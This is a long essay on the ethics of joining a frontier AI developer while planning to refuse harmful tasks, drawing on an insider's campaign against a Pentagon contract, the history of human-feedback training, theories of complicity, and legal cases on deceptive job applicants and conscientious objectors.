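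On 25 February Turner read that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to drop its limits on military use. He was at an AI ethics conference in Paris, and asked the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio to publicly support Anthropic. Bengio's office declined. Russell agreed to try, and the organisation he chairs promised to poll its members on a statement, but neither the poll nor the statement appeared. Inside Google, Turner organised the petition, which asked Dean to oppose a deal.

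In March Turner helped collect signatures for a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had sued the Pentagon. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, eight of them through Turner, and so did Dean. This was probably the campaign's most visible success. The New York Times reported that the signatures had added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of a military contract, as it had in 2018.

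Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would never accept such terms. He didn't believe them, and used his holiday to write a 25-page alternative. It included contract language ruling out certain uses and a plan for a review body, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise on government contracts. If Google's leaders overruled that body, all the company's AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. At lunch on 17 March he proposed that Dean lead it, but Dean did not take up the idea.

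On 1 April Turner sent the document to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to more junior colleagues, who liked the document but said he wouldn't hear back for months. He then offered to fly to London to answer the senior pair's questions, but they never replied. In late April he and more than 600 other employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night. He left on 9 June, according to his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

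According to Turner, the contract contains no binding restriction on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. His efforts may have made the Pentagon hesitate for a few weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Dean left Google in August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure with the contract. Turner knows of only one other person who resigned over the contract, a director who worked on Android phone security.

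Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and infers from the weak terms that Dean never made that threat. Turner may be right, but Google might also have let him leave. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, but thinks a second refusal by a large company, after Anthropic's, might have given the others courage.

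A newcomer could have done some of this, such as writing to Dean, which required only courage. Turner also gathered signatures and won the backing of several senior employees, which a newcomer would probably have found harder. Even with that support, he worried about relying on a group, because Google could offer the group's most senior members retention bonuses of $15 million and the rest would be discouraged. He concluded that society can't rely on insiders to stick to their principles, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

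### Leaving or refusing

Several of Kabir's critics prefer resignation because everyone can understand it. When Coxon left, the public knew what he had done and could check it. An employee who stays but declines certain tasks asks outsiders to trust that she really declines them, that the work she still does is harmless, and that she would leave if it weren't. Outsiders can confirm very little of this, and she can easily fool herself about it too. Movements that depend on shared standards especially need rules that members can see each other keeping, and a rule against working at a frontier developer is much simpler than one that allows working there only on the right things.

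Kabir replies that when a person of conscience resigns, someone with fewer scruples takes the job. That is a real loss if the job involves discretion, such as deciding whether a test result is worrying enough to report. It matters less for a task the employee would have refused anyway. If Marta won't build the test, her manager needs somebody else to build it whether she stays or goes, and her staying only keeps a less scrupulous successor from taking over her other work. How far replacement excuses or condemns taking the job in the first place is a separate question.

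People who leave can also do things that employees can't. One commenter pointed out that former employees of AI developers have founded many of the best-known safety nonprofits, helped by the credibility they had gained as employees. But a newcomer who resigns after a few months has gained less of that credibility.

Refusing and resigning can be steps in the same plan. An employee can object openly, see how the company responds, and, if it responds badly, leave with a specific account of what happened. Turner did something like this, although he campaigned rather than refusing assigned work, and his essay is persuasive partly because he can list everything he tried before leaving. An employee who refuses first risks being dismissed before she is ready to leave.

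### When AI can do the refused task

A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. AI developers have begun to automate their own research. In their letter of July 2026, the employees asked for tools to slow this trend.

Suppose the test Marta refuses to build consists of ten pieces, each about three hours' work. If AI agents can finish two of them without help, her refusal leaves 24 hours of work for a colleague. If they can finish five, it leaves 15 hours, and perhaps less, because the colleague may be able to fix some of the agents' failed attempts in less time than starting from scratch would take.

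Some employees will probably lose more leverage than others. Agents are easiest to use on tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can check quickly, so an engineer who refuses work that depends on judgement may still be hard to replace. A few people may gain leverage for a while, because a researcher who directs many agents well and then stops could delay far more than one person's work.

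Automation weakens a newcomer's case for waiting to refuse. Someone who plans to obey for a year first may find that AI agents learn the job before she gains much standing in it. Automation reduces the value of speaking out much less. If a company needs fewer people to build a model, fewer will know what happened during its development, and each witness will matter more.

### If many applicants had the same plan

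A single applicant who intends to refuse is hard to identify, and a company has little reason to try. Companies would behave differently if dozens of applicants did this. No developer seems to have said publicly that it screens for such people, but recruiters can read the open forums where the idea is discussed. The easiest step would be to ask every candidate whether there is any work they would decline, and to record the answer. A company could also search applicants' public writing, keep new hires away from sensitive projects for a year, or delay the vesting of their first shares.

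Asking candidates directly whether they plan to refuse work would identify only those who answer honestly. The company would end up with fewer open objectors and a larger share of secret ones, and might then grow suspicious of anyone who worries about AI risk. If two in every hundred such applicants planned to refuse, a developer would probably accept this to hire the other 98. If 30 did, it might prefer people who had never thought about AI risk, which would hurt its safety teams first.

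Screening would also hurt the company, because many of the best researchers worry and may not want to work for an employer that treats worry as a warning sign. A developer might do better to agree exemptions with a few strong candidates before hiring them, on terms like those Leo Gao has worked under at OpenAI. Applicants with rare skills could bargain for that. Marta, who has no reputation and is competing with hundreds of other engineers, would more likely be rejected.

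## Does taking the job do harm even if harmful tasks are refused?

If the developer hires Marta and she refuses every task she considers harmful, she will still do other work for the company, probably safety work. Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero about joining a frontier AI developer, and he always tells them not to. Some reply that they would decline capabilities work. Rogero doesn't expect anyone to force it on them, but he objects that most of the safety work they would do instead helps the company build larger models, or gives it an excuse to, without solving the hard problems of alignment.

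### How safety work can help a company scale up

Rogero agrees with Marta that the companies are racing to build AI they don't know how to control. He adds that a company under that much pressure will use anything its researchers discover to move faster. An employee can choose which tasks to accept but has little say over how colleagues use the results.

He gives several examples. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a neural network, may discover something that lets the company train its next model more cheaply. Scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI on work too hard for people to check, relies on building AI as good as human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Safety staff may write a test for dangerous abilities, and engineers may then keep adjusting a model until it scores higher on it. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s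 net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, adds that a report about an alarming new ability can give colleagues the idea of developing it.

A company can also use safety work as an excuse for scaling, even if nobody applies the results. It can point to a respected safety team when recruiting idealistic researchers, lobbying politicians or selling to customers. Ellen calls this safety-washing. Marta can reduce the first kind of harm by choosing her projects carefully, but that does little about the second, because the company benefits from having her on the team whatever she works on.

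Rogero credits the developers with some valuable research, including a good share of the world's work on interpretability. But he thinks this is far too little compared with the effort they put into making models stronger, and he doesn't expect one more researcher to change that.

### What happened with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, is the best test of Rogero's argument because its effects are now well known. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because its training data contains many lists of questions. Training on people's ratings made models answer instead. This was progress on alignment in a modest sense, because models did more of what their users wanted, but it also made chatbots worth paying for. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a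 model trained this way to those of a model without this training that was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it released late that year.

Someone who joined OpenAI to work on human feedback, and refused everything labelled capabilities work, would therefore still have helped to speed up the race. 80,000 Hours thinks that building larger models accelerates AI more than the training that comes afterwards, but acknowledges that this training also accelerates AI by making products that attract investment.

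It is harder to say whether training models with human feedback left the world worse off. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but notes that people disagree strongly about which research does. One of Rogero's critics argued that today's language models are better aligned than anyone would have imagined ten years ago. Another commenter answered that users can still get these models to break their rules, and that this kind of alignment wouldn't help against a superintelligence. They could both be right. The history of human feedback strongly supports Rogero's claim that safety work can enable scaling, but it is weaker evidence that the work fails to address the hard problems. It is also an extreme case, since few safety projects turn into a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

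### Can anyone work on alignment without helping capabilities?

Some people think the overlap between safety and capabilities work is a reason for safety researchers to worry less about contributing to capabilities. One forum commenter argued that researchers couldn't make real progress on alignment until they saw the systems companies actually build, because alignment depends on the details of those systems. Future alignment methods will probably be useful for both safety and sales, as human feedback is. If so, anyone who avoids every contribution to capabilities will also have to avoid alignment work, and people with fewer scruples will decide how safe the systems are.

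The person arguing with this commenter agreed about the overlap but wanted to slow down both kinds of work, so that society would have time to make companies liable for harm their systems do and to develop technology that makes people more capable instead of replacing them. The commenter guessed in reply that if only the worried researchers quit, the field would slow by 1 percent and its awareness of risk would fall by 10 percent. The two disagree mainly about whether departures could ever add up to a general slowdown, and one applicant's decision makes almost no difference to whether they do.

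A related reply to Rogero is that outside research is wasted unless someone inside a developer uses it. Rogero answered that if outsiders wrote a flawless alignment manual, the capabilities staff could follow it. But outsiders are much more likely to produce partial, disputed results, and then it would help to have someone inside who understood the results and argued for using them.

Another critic said that Rogero's case fails if a developer has even a 20 percent chance of aligning superintelligence, because raising that to 20.01 percent would be an incredible achievement for one person. One reply assumed that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80 percent chance of solving the problem themselves. The new employee leaves them less time by speeding up the company. According to the reply, if this cuts the nonprofits' chance by just 0.0025 percentage points, the employee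 has done no good overall.

That figure is correct if one success is enough and the two groups' chances are independent. The employee's extra 0.01 points matter only in the 20 percent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. The nonprofits' loss of 0.0025 points matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the company fails, so it subtracts the same amount. But the result depends heavily on the optimistic figure for the nonprofits. If their chance is 10 percent, the break-even loss is about 0.011 points, more than four times as much. Small accelerations should therefore worry people who think outsiders can solve alignment more than people who think only the developers can.

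### Why the line is hard to draw in advance

Marta intends to accept tests that detect dangerous behaviour and refuse tests that help the training staff make a model stronger. Suppose her manager asks her to write a test of whether a model can find security holes in software. The safety team needs it to decide whether the model is safe to release. Six months later, the training staff start using the same test to choose between two versions of the next model, because customers will pay for an AI that can find bugs. The test Marta accepted as safety work is now also used for capabilities work, even though her code hasn't changed.

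Whether a task does harm therefore depends partly on things she can't know when she accepts it, such as who will get the results and what they will do with them. She could ask her manager to keep the test away from the training staff, but she may not be able to check that this happens. A stricter rule, like Leo Gao's proposed pledge, prevents more of these mistakes but also rules out more useful safety work. Under a looser rule, she might help invent the next version of human feedback.

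Speeding up AI may not always be harmful. 80,000 Hours describes an argument that slowing down today could make later progress faster and more dangerous, because chips would keep accumulating and developers could suddenly put them to use. It also says that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by staying ahead of careless ones. Someone convinced by either argument would accept tasks that Marta refuses.

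Some jobs are easier to classify. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however responsible the company is, while a communications job is useful only if the company is responsible. But people may end up doing different work from what they applied for. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles, and Ellen warns that managers can assign researchers to work they never agreed to do. An applicant who plans to refuse harmful tasks will therefore have to keep deciding which tasks are harmful for as long as she stays.

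### Do decent employees give the company cover?

Even if Marta classifies every task correctly, her presence may make the company look better than it is. One of Kabir's commenters made this point with the biblical story of Sodom and Gomorrah, cities that God does not destroy until Lot, a good man, has left. On this view, every respectable person who stays at the company protects it.

In the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a forum post addressed to employees of AI developers, one participant argued that companies use alignment research as a main excuse for continuing very dangerous work. The participant thought policymakers would be much more likely to take notice if all the alignment researchers resigned together and said publicly that the race was insane. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted this, arguing that policymakers can mistake much of the ordinary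 work of training a model, such as stopping it from flattering users, for alignment research. Most people who do that work don't think much about catastrophic risk and wouldn't resign, the researcher said, so the company would still have a safety team to show visitors.

The researcher's reply weakens the case for a mass resignation, and it also suggests that one unknown newcomer does very little to protect the company from criticism. A famous safety researcher does more, because outsiders may treat her decision to join as an endorsement. Open refusal should reduce this effect if outsiders hear about it, though the company can then present her as proof that it tolerates dissent. Otherwise, they will see only that another person who worries about AI was willing to work there.

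In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic partly so that people wouldn't read too much into his move. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of that than he would like. He also wrote that the technology it is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

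Even so, Carlsmith doesn't think that whether Anthropic does net harm settles whether he should work there. He knows people concerned about safety who work at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to work there. But he says in a footnote that, as a first approximation, he expects employees to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. The effects of a particular job can outweigh this. For example, a security engineer who stops a hostile government from stealing a model might do more good than harm, even at a reckless developer.

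Carlsmith thinks a job's good effects leave open whether taking it is morally permissible. Some decision theorists think he should choose as if he were also choosing for everyone who reasons as he does. An Anthropic employee in the debate about public stances applied a similar idea to capabilities work. This employee sees acceleration as a downside but thinks the work is probably good on balance, because Anthropic in particular should have more influence. The employee would probably quit if many people at other developers felt the same way about racing, but doesn't think enough of them reason like this.

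A critic of Carlsmith's post said it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the company, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does show that a company's doing harm doesn't make every job there wrong. But he relies on his intuitions about people he knows, and he had a specific job in mind, helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Even if Marta refuses harmful tasks, she would still have to show that the tasks she accepts do enough good to outweigh what the company gains from employing her.

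### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about recommending jobs at frontier AI companies. When Ellen urged it to stop, it replied that even a role outside safety could be the best career step for some readers. It has since rewritten its guide because events in the preceding year made it more concerned about the companies. It now sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It considers some roles in safety, security and governance among the most useful jobs anywhere for people who suit them. It advises readers to avoid most others, including sales, design and work on more powerful models, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

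The guide offers little support for joining in order to refuse. It says the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, although it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. It also advises employees to spend almost all their working time doing the job well, because criticism from a high performer carries far more weight.

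### Replaceability and George the chemist

Many people who take these jobs say that someone else would do the work if they didn't. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this defence through an invented chemist named George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart). George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

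A consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, would say George should accept because his family will be better off and the weapons research will go more slowly. Williams was troubled both by this answer and by how obvious it is on the utilitarian view. He argued that this reasoning ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and his rival develops a new nerve agent, the rival acted for their own reasons, and George did not make it happen, even if he could perhaps have prevented it.

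Williams connected this idea with integrity. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) illustrates the kind of commitment he had in mind with the lecturer's commitment to looking after one particular son, whom the lecturer would not neglect just because other children could use the attention more. George's opposition to chemical warfare is a commitment of this sort, and the utilitarian asks him to drop it whenever someone else's plans make dropping it useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams tried in much of his work to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

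Williams thought utilitarians could not give much weight to the guilt George would feel, even though counting it might lead them to a more comfortable answer. If taking the job is best, then by utilitarian standards George has done nothing wrong and his guilt is irrational. Calling him squeamish does not help either, because it treats his discomfort as an unpleasant sensation, when for George it expresses the belief that the work is wrong.

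Even someone who accepts the consequentialist answer for George should hesitate to apply it to a job at an AI developer. Williams stipulates that there is one post and that a keener chemist will fill it if George declines. 80,000 Hours points out that a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person in line, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies can't find enough talented people, so an extra recruit probably increases the total amount of work done. If Marta's post would otherwise stay empty for three months, nobody else would have done a quarter of her first year's work. 80,000 Hours also argues, much as Williams does, that according to common sense people have a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if it would get done anyway.

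Other people use replaceability to argue for joining. One commenter on Ellen's post wrote that whoever took the job instead would be slightly less skilled and care less about safety, so even capabilities jobs are probably worth taking. Colleagues may also find a safety specialist's fears easier to dismiss than those of an engineer who builds the models. Ellen would rather less talented people joined, and wants the whole community of people worried about AI to stop endorsing these employers. Rogero said he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job.

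If a colleague can build Marta's test within a few days, Marta would do little extra harm by building it, but she would also achieve little by refusing. She has to make the same assumption about how easily she can be replaced when she estimates the harm and the good she would do.

### What theories of complicity add

Some philosophers argue that people can share responsibility for a wrong even if they made no measurable difference to it. Christopher Kutz's best-known example, in *Complicity* (2000), is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs changed the outcome much, yet it would be strange to conclude that none of the crews bore any responsibility. Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they made. If he is right, Marta can't excuse doing a harmful task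 by saying that a colleague would have done it.

An employee who refuses a harmful task stays out of that project. But if she agrees to repair the shared software that runs all the team's tests, including the ones she won't write, she is knowingly helping to make a stronger model, even though she disapproves of that aim.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes, how much they know, and how far they share the wrongdoers' purpose. They also think a complicit act can be right. One of their cases is the refugee camps outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. The killers controlled the camps and took some of the aid. Some aid workers left for that reason, and others stayed because the refugees needed them.

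On this account, open refusal counts in Marta's favour, since it reduces her contribution and shows that she doesn't share the company's purpose. But it counts against her that she would accept the job already believing that the company does serious harm. A veteran who joined in good faith and changed his mind later did much of his work without believing it was wrong. People who think the developers do good won't share this concern, because they see no wrongdoing for Marta to be complicit in.

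### Months of work one already believes wrong

Delayed refusal is the version of the plan that needs the most justification, because Marta would build the harmful tests for a year before refusing. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours defends something similar, taking a capabilities job to do more for safety later. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only a six-thousandth to the field. The expert thought the skills and influence gained would matter far more for safety than that small addition.

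A six-thousandth of a catastrophe can still be a lot of harm, though, and one person's contribution to safety may also be a small fraction. The expert also assumed that speeding up AI at the time reduced safety only a little compared with the benefit of being well placed when the critical period came. That assumption gets weaker as the period approaches, and many people attracted to the plan, including Kabir, believe that little time is left. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, and it generally recommends looking hard for another route, but it doesn't go so far as to say that the argument is never right.

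Marta can't use George's excuse here, that he would slow the research by doing the job with less zeal than his rival. She has to impress her colleagues, so she must do the harmful work well, perhaps better than the person she displaced. It would be better to earn her standing through tasks she considers acceptable, even if that takes longer. If she can, the year of harmful work is unnecessary. Otherwise, she is proposing to endanger people who have not agreed to it, for the sake of a later refusal she may never make. That might be defensible for a few weeks of slightly harmful work with a large and likely benefit at the end, but it is very hard to defend for a year of work that she thinks could contribute to a catastrophe.

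### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much depends on follow-through. All the numbers are invented. Let R be the value of joining and then refusing or leaving as planned, and H the harm of joining and failing to. O is the value of the best job Marta could get outside the developers, and q is the chance that she follows through. The expected value of joining is

q × R − (1 − q) × H.

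Joining beats the outside job if this is greater than O, which means that

q > (O + H) / (R + H).

With R = 10, H = 20 and O = 4, the threshold is 24/30, or 0.8. If Marta believes that q is 0.9, she expects joining to be worth 9 − 2 = 7 units, more than the 4 she could achieve elsewhere. If q is really 0.6, joining is worth 6 − 8 = −2 units, which is a net harm and 6 units worse than taking the other job. Each 0.1 by which she overestimates q makes joining worth 3 units less than she expects, so the evidence on how often people carry out such plans matters a great deal.

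The threshold depends on the other numbers. If Marta does 3 units of harm before she refuses, R falls to 7 and she needs a q of about 0.89. If the outside job is worth as much as R, she has to be certain of following through to break even. Someone who thinks the developer does good on balance might say that an employee who never refuses anything still does 3 units of good, which makes H −3 and lowers the threshold to about 0.14. People who agree about how likely Marta is to follow through can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the job because they disagree about the developer.

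The model allows only two outcomes, although she might refuse some harmful tasks and give in on others. It also assumes that she can estimate R and H, but the same optimism that inflates her q may inflate her estimate of what refusing would achieve. H should count only the harm she does beyond what a replacement would have done, and nobody knows how much a replacement would have done. The model also has no term for the legitimacy she gives the company or the example she sets for other applicants.

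The formula also uses the same q in every situation, but refusing is probably hardest when most is at stake. Suppose that half the time her refusal would be worth 18 units and she has a 50 percent chance of going through with it, and half the time it would be worth 2 and she has a 90 percent chance. On average, R is still 10 and q is 0.7, so the formula gives joining a value of 1, but calculating the two situations separately gives −0.6.

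Finally, in the model, good that Marta does later can offset harm she does herself. Williams and Kutz would both object to that. If they are right, even a q of 0.95 would not make it acceptable for her to build the test.

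## Is it honest to take a job while intending to refuse part of it?

An estimate of the good and harm Marta might do leaves out what she owes the company. If it hires her, it gives her a salary, confidential information and her colleagues' time, and in return she agrees to work. Offer letters rarely list specific tasks, so both sides rely on assumptions about what she will do. Whether Marta deceives the company depends on which of its assumptions she knows to be false and what she did to encourage them.

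### Agreeing limits before hiring

Suppose that before signing a job offer, Marta tells the hiring manager that she will build tests that detect dangerous behaviour but not tests for tuning a training run, and the manager agrees. She has not wronged the company, even if it later regrets the agreement, because it knew which work she would refuse when it hired her.

She has to be specific about what she will refuse. If she says only that she won't do "anything harmful", the manager may assume she means work like bioweapons and agree to something she didn't intend. She should also get the agreement in writing, because a new manager who doesn't know about it will expect her to do everything her job title suggests. The best time to raise it is probably after the offer and before she signs, when the company has decided it wants her but can still easily change its mind.

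An applicant who says in advance that she will refuse some of the work may not be hired. Ellinor Grimmark, a Swedish nurse who trained as a midwife, told several clinics that she would not take part in abortions, and none of them would employ her. She had not misled any employer, but she lost her case in Sweden's Labour Court, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected her complaint in 2020.

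### Saying nothing

Now suppose nobody asks Marta whether there is work she would refuse, and she doesn't mention any. The manager believes she will do any reasonable work the job involves. She never said so, but she encouraged that belief by accepting the job after reading its description.

Applicants can keep many things from an employer without doing anything wrong, because the employer has no right to be told everything it wants to know. Many people, for example, take a job expecting to leave in about two years. The employer may hope they will stay longer, but it gets a full month's work for every month's pay, and under at-will employment it is just as free to end the arrangement. Similarly, a woman who hopes to have a child soon doesn't have to say so.

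Marta's intention is different because it concerns the work itself. If she expects 20 assignments a year and would refuse one, the company gets nearly everything it bargained for. If she would refuse ten, she is letting it pay her for a job she intends to do only half of. If the company advertised for someone to build tests for the training staff, applying without saying she would refuse that work comes close to telling the company she will do it.

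People disagree about how much an employee implicitly promises. In the comments on *OpenAI employees, now is the time to stop doing good work*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one participant argued that every contract includes an unwritten promise that neither side is using it to harm the other, and that employees lead their colleagues to expect, every day, that they are on the same team. Another participant replied that employees agree to do certain work for pay and don't promise to serve whatever the chief executive thinks the company's interests are. On this view, the point of a contract is to spell out obligations so that nobody has to rely on implicit ones. Even this narrower view would not excuse Marta's silence about half the job, because she would still owe the work she had agreed to do.

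Keeping quiet about a plan to refuse work is harder to defend if you delay the refusal than if you refuse from the start, because Marta would keep quiet until her colleagues relied on her and then use that reliance as leverage. Someone who plans to leave in two years may also keep quiet, perhaps to avoid losing a promotion, but they aren't building trust in order to use it against the people who gave it.

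### Union organisers who take jobs in order to organise

American labour law has dealt with employees who have a second purpose. Unions sometimes send members to get jobs at non-union companies and organise the workforce, a practice known as salting. In the Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Town & Country Electric, Inc* (1995), eleven union members, including two professional union staff, had applied to an electrical contractor. The company refused to interview ten of them, and the eleventh got a job but lost it within days. All eleven intended to organise the company if hired, and the union would have paid them while they did so.

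The Court held unanimously that a worker can be a company's "employee" under the National Labor Relations Act even while a union is paying that worker to help organise the company. It did not decide whether the contractor had broken the law by turning the applicants away.

The contractor had warned that organisers might quit just when it needed them. The Court answered that a worker who had found a better job might do the same, and that a company worried about this could offer fixed-term contracts or negotiate a notice period. The Court also accepted that a person can work for two employers at once. It cited a textbook example of a city detective who takes a job as a waiter and searches customers' pockets while serving their meals. He works for the restaurant when he waits on tables and for the city when he searches.

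The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, later limited the protection for job applicants in *Toering Electric Co* (2007). A union had sent a contractor the résumés of 18 members, some years out of date. The contractor had earlier offered jobs to six members to settle previous charges, and none had turned up for work. The NLRB held that the Act protects applicants against hiring discrimination only if they are genuinely interested in establishing an employment relationship with the employer. It also held that its General Counsel, who prosecutes these cases, bears the ultimate burden of proving that interest. It then sent the dispute over the 18 résumés back to a judge to apply the new test.

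The vote was three to two. According to the NLRB's announcement (2007), the dissenters thought the law should consider the employer's motive rather than the applicant's intentions, and that the majority had legalised a form of discrimination. The test was still in use in July 2025, when the NLRB's acting general counsel issued non-binding guidance on how to investigate such applicants, according to Proskauer's *Hold the Salt*. Littler's *Acting NLRB General Counsel Issues Guidance Salting Cases* notes that the previous administration had wanted to challenge the 2007 decision.

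Marta would pass the test, since she wants the job and would turn up for it. But she probably couldn't claim the protection, because the Act covers organising and other joint action by employees, and she would be refusing alone, for her own reasons. Organisers also have a better excuse for keeping their plans quiet, because they have a legal right to organise and an employer that learned of those plans might illegally refuse to hire them. A developer could usually turn Marta down legally because she wouldn't build its tests.

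### Giving a false answer

Suppose the interviewer asks Marta whether there is any work she would decline, and she says no. This is a lie even if she would refuse only one task in 20, and it denies the company the chance to decide whether to hire her knowing that she would refuse some work. She could have declined to answer, or said truthfully that she would want to judge some assignments case by case, which would let the interviewer ask which ones.

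Someone who thinks the company endangers everyone may consider the lie justified, just as most people would lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding. This is an argument for sometimes lying, and it is strongest when the lie is likely to prevent the harm and no honest alternative would work as well. Marta's lie would only get her a job in which she might later refuse work that a colleague could do instead.

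The best-known American case about lying to get a job is *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999), decided by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1992 two ABC reporters, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, applied to work at Food Lion supermarkets using false identities and references, without mentioning ABC. Dale worked there for one week and Barnett for two. They secretly recorded about 45 hours of film, some of which seemed to show staff repackaging fish that was past its date. Food Lion sued over the reporters' methods rather than the truth of ABC's broadcast. A jury awarded it $1,400 in compensation for fraud and more than $5.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $315,000.

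The Fourth Circuit reversed the fraud verdict, which also ended the punitive damages. Nobody disputed that the reporters had lied knowingly and meant Food Lion to rely on the lies. But fraud also requires an injury caused by reasonable reliance on the lie, and the court found none. Food Lion wanted to recover the cost of hiring and training two people who soon left. The court said the jobs were at will, so the company could not reasonably have assumed that the reporters would stay. Food Lion also wanted their wages back, but it had paid those because they turned up and did their tasks. Dale's supervisor had said she would "make a good meat wrapper". Judge Niemeyer, dissenting in part in *Food Lion, Inc. v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc.*, thought there was ample evidence of fraud.

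The court upheld two other verdicts under the law of North and South Carolina. It held that the reporters had breached their duty of loyalty to Food Lion, because they intended to act against its interests for the benefit of ABC, their main employer. It also held that they had trespassed, because secretly filming in areas closed to the public went beyond their permission to be there. Their lies on the application forms did not make them trespassers. The damages for both came to $2. The court had to predict how the states' own judges would rule, but in 2001 North Carolina's Supreme Court declined, in *Dalton v. Camp*, to recognise a separate claim for breach of an employee's duty of loyalty.

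If Marta lied at her interview and then did most of her work well, a company that sued her for fraud might lose for the same reason Food Lion did. She would still have been dishonest, as the reporters were even though they won on the fraud claim. Her open refusals would be very different from the reporters' secret filming, because her manager would know about each one. Planning to leave would be much closer to what the reporters did if she joined mainly to collect confidential material for when she leaves.

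### Taking pay for work one does not intend to do

A person could also take the job and salary while intending to do almost nothing. Even if they never say anything false, accepting a job amounts to promising to work, and the company pays them every month because it believes that promise. This wrongs the company more than silence about a limit on what work they will do, because the company gets almost nothing for the salary.

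Lawyers use the term "promissory fraud" for a promise made with no intention of keeping it. Making a promise implies that you intend to keep it, so the deception happens when the promise is made. Someone who means to keep a promise and later breaks it may be liable for breach of contract, but has not committed fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court allowed a man to sue a company for fraud after it persuaded him to leave a job in New York for one in Los Angeles. He said the company had made promises about pay and job security that it never meant to keep.

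Employees can commit promissory fraud too. The employer would have to prove that the employee made a promise without intending to keep it and meant the employer to rely on it, and that the employer reasonably did so and suffered a loss as a result. That would be hard to prove against Marta over a few refused tasks. Breaking a promise does not show that she never meant to keep it, although a forum post describing her plan would be useful evidence for the employer. Someone who took a large signing bonus and then did nothing would be at greater legal risk, because the company's loss would be clear and the employee could not argue, as the reporters could, that they had earned their pay.

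If the same person announced on the first morning that they would do no work, they would no longer be deceiving their employer, but they would probably lose the job.

### Doctors who refuse to provide some treatments

Medicine has a long-running debate about people who enter the profession unwilling to do all of its work. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006) that people whose values make them unwilling to offer legal and beneficial care should not be doctors. His main concern is for patients. If treatment depends on the doctor's values, two women with the same medical need may get different care. Patients also lose time looking for a willing doctor, and those with less education may not know they can ask for another one.

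The bioethicist Mark Wicclair thinks that doctors who have to do things they believe are seriously wrong suffer a real loss of moral integrity, and that hospitals should spare them this when they can. Under the conditions he set in *Managing Conscientious Objection in Health Care Institutions* (2014), a refusal must not keep patients from timely information, referral or treatment, or put an excessive burden on colleagues or the hospital. Objectors should also tell their department heads in advance whenever feasible.

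A large city hospital with ten willing doctors could easily meet Wicclair's conditions, but the only doctor in a remote district could not. Much of the disagreement is about how often hospitals can accommodate objectors without patients suffering for it. The two philosophers are closer on disclosure than they seem, since Wicclair's advice on advance notice gives little support to a doctor who hides an objection until the patient is waiting.

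### Soldiers who volunteer

A volunteer soldier might enlist intending to fight in just wars and refuse unjust ones. American recruits must say whether they are conscientious objectors, which the military defines as people who object to war in any form, so this recruit can truthfully answer no. The military does not excuse soldiers who object only to a particular war, and the Supreme Court accepted that distinction in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), which arose from the Vietnam draft.

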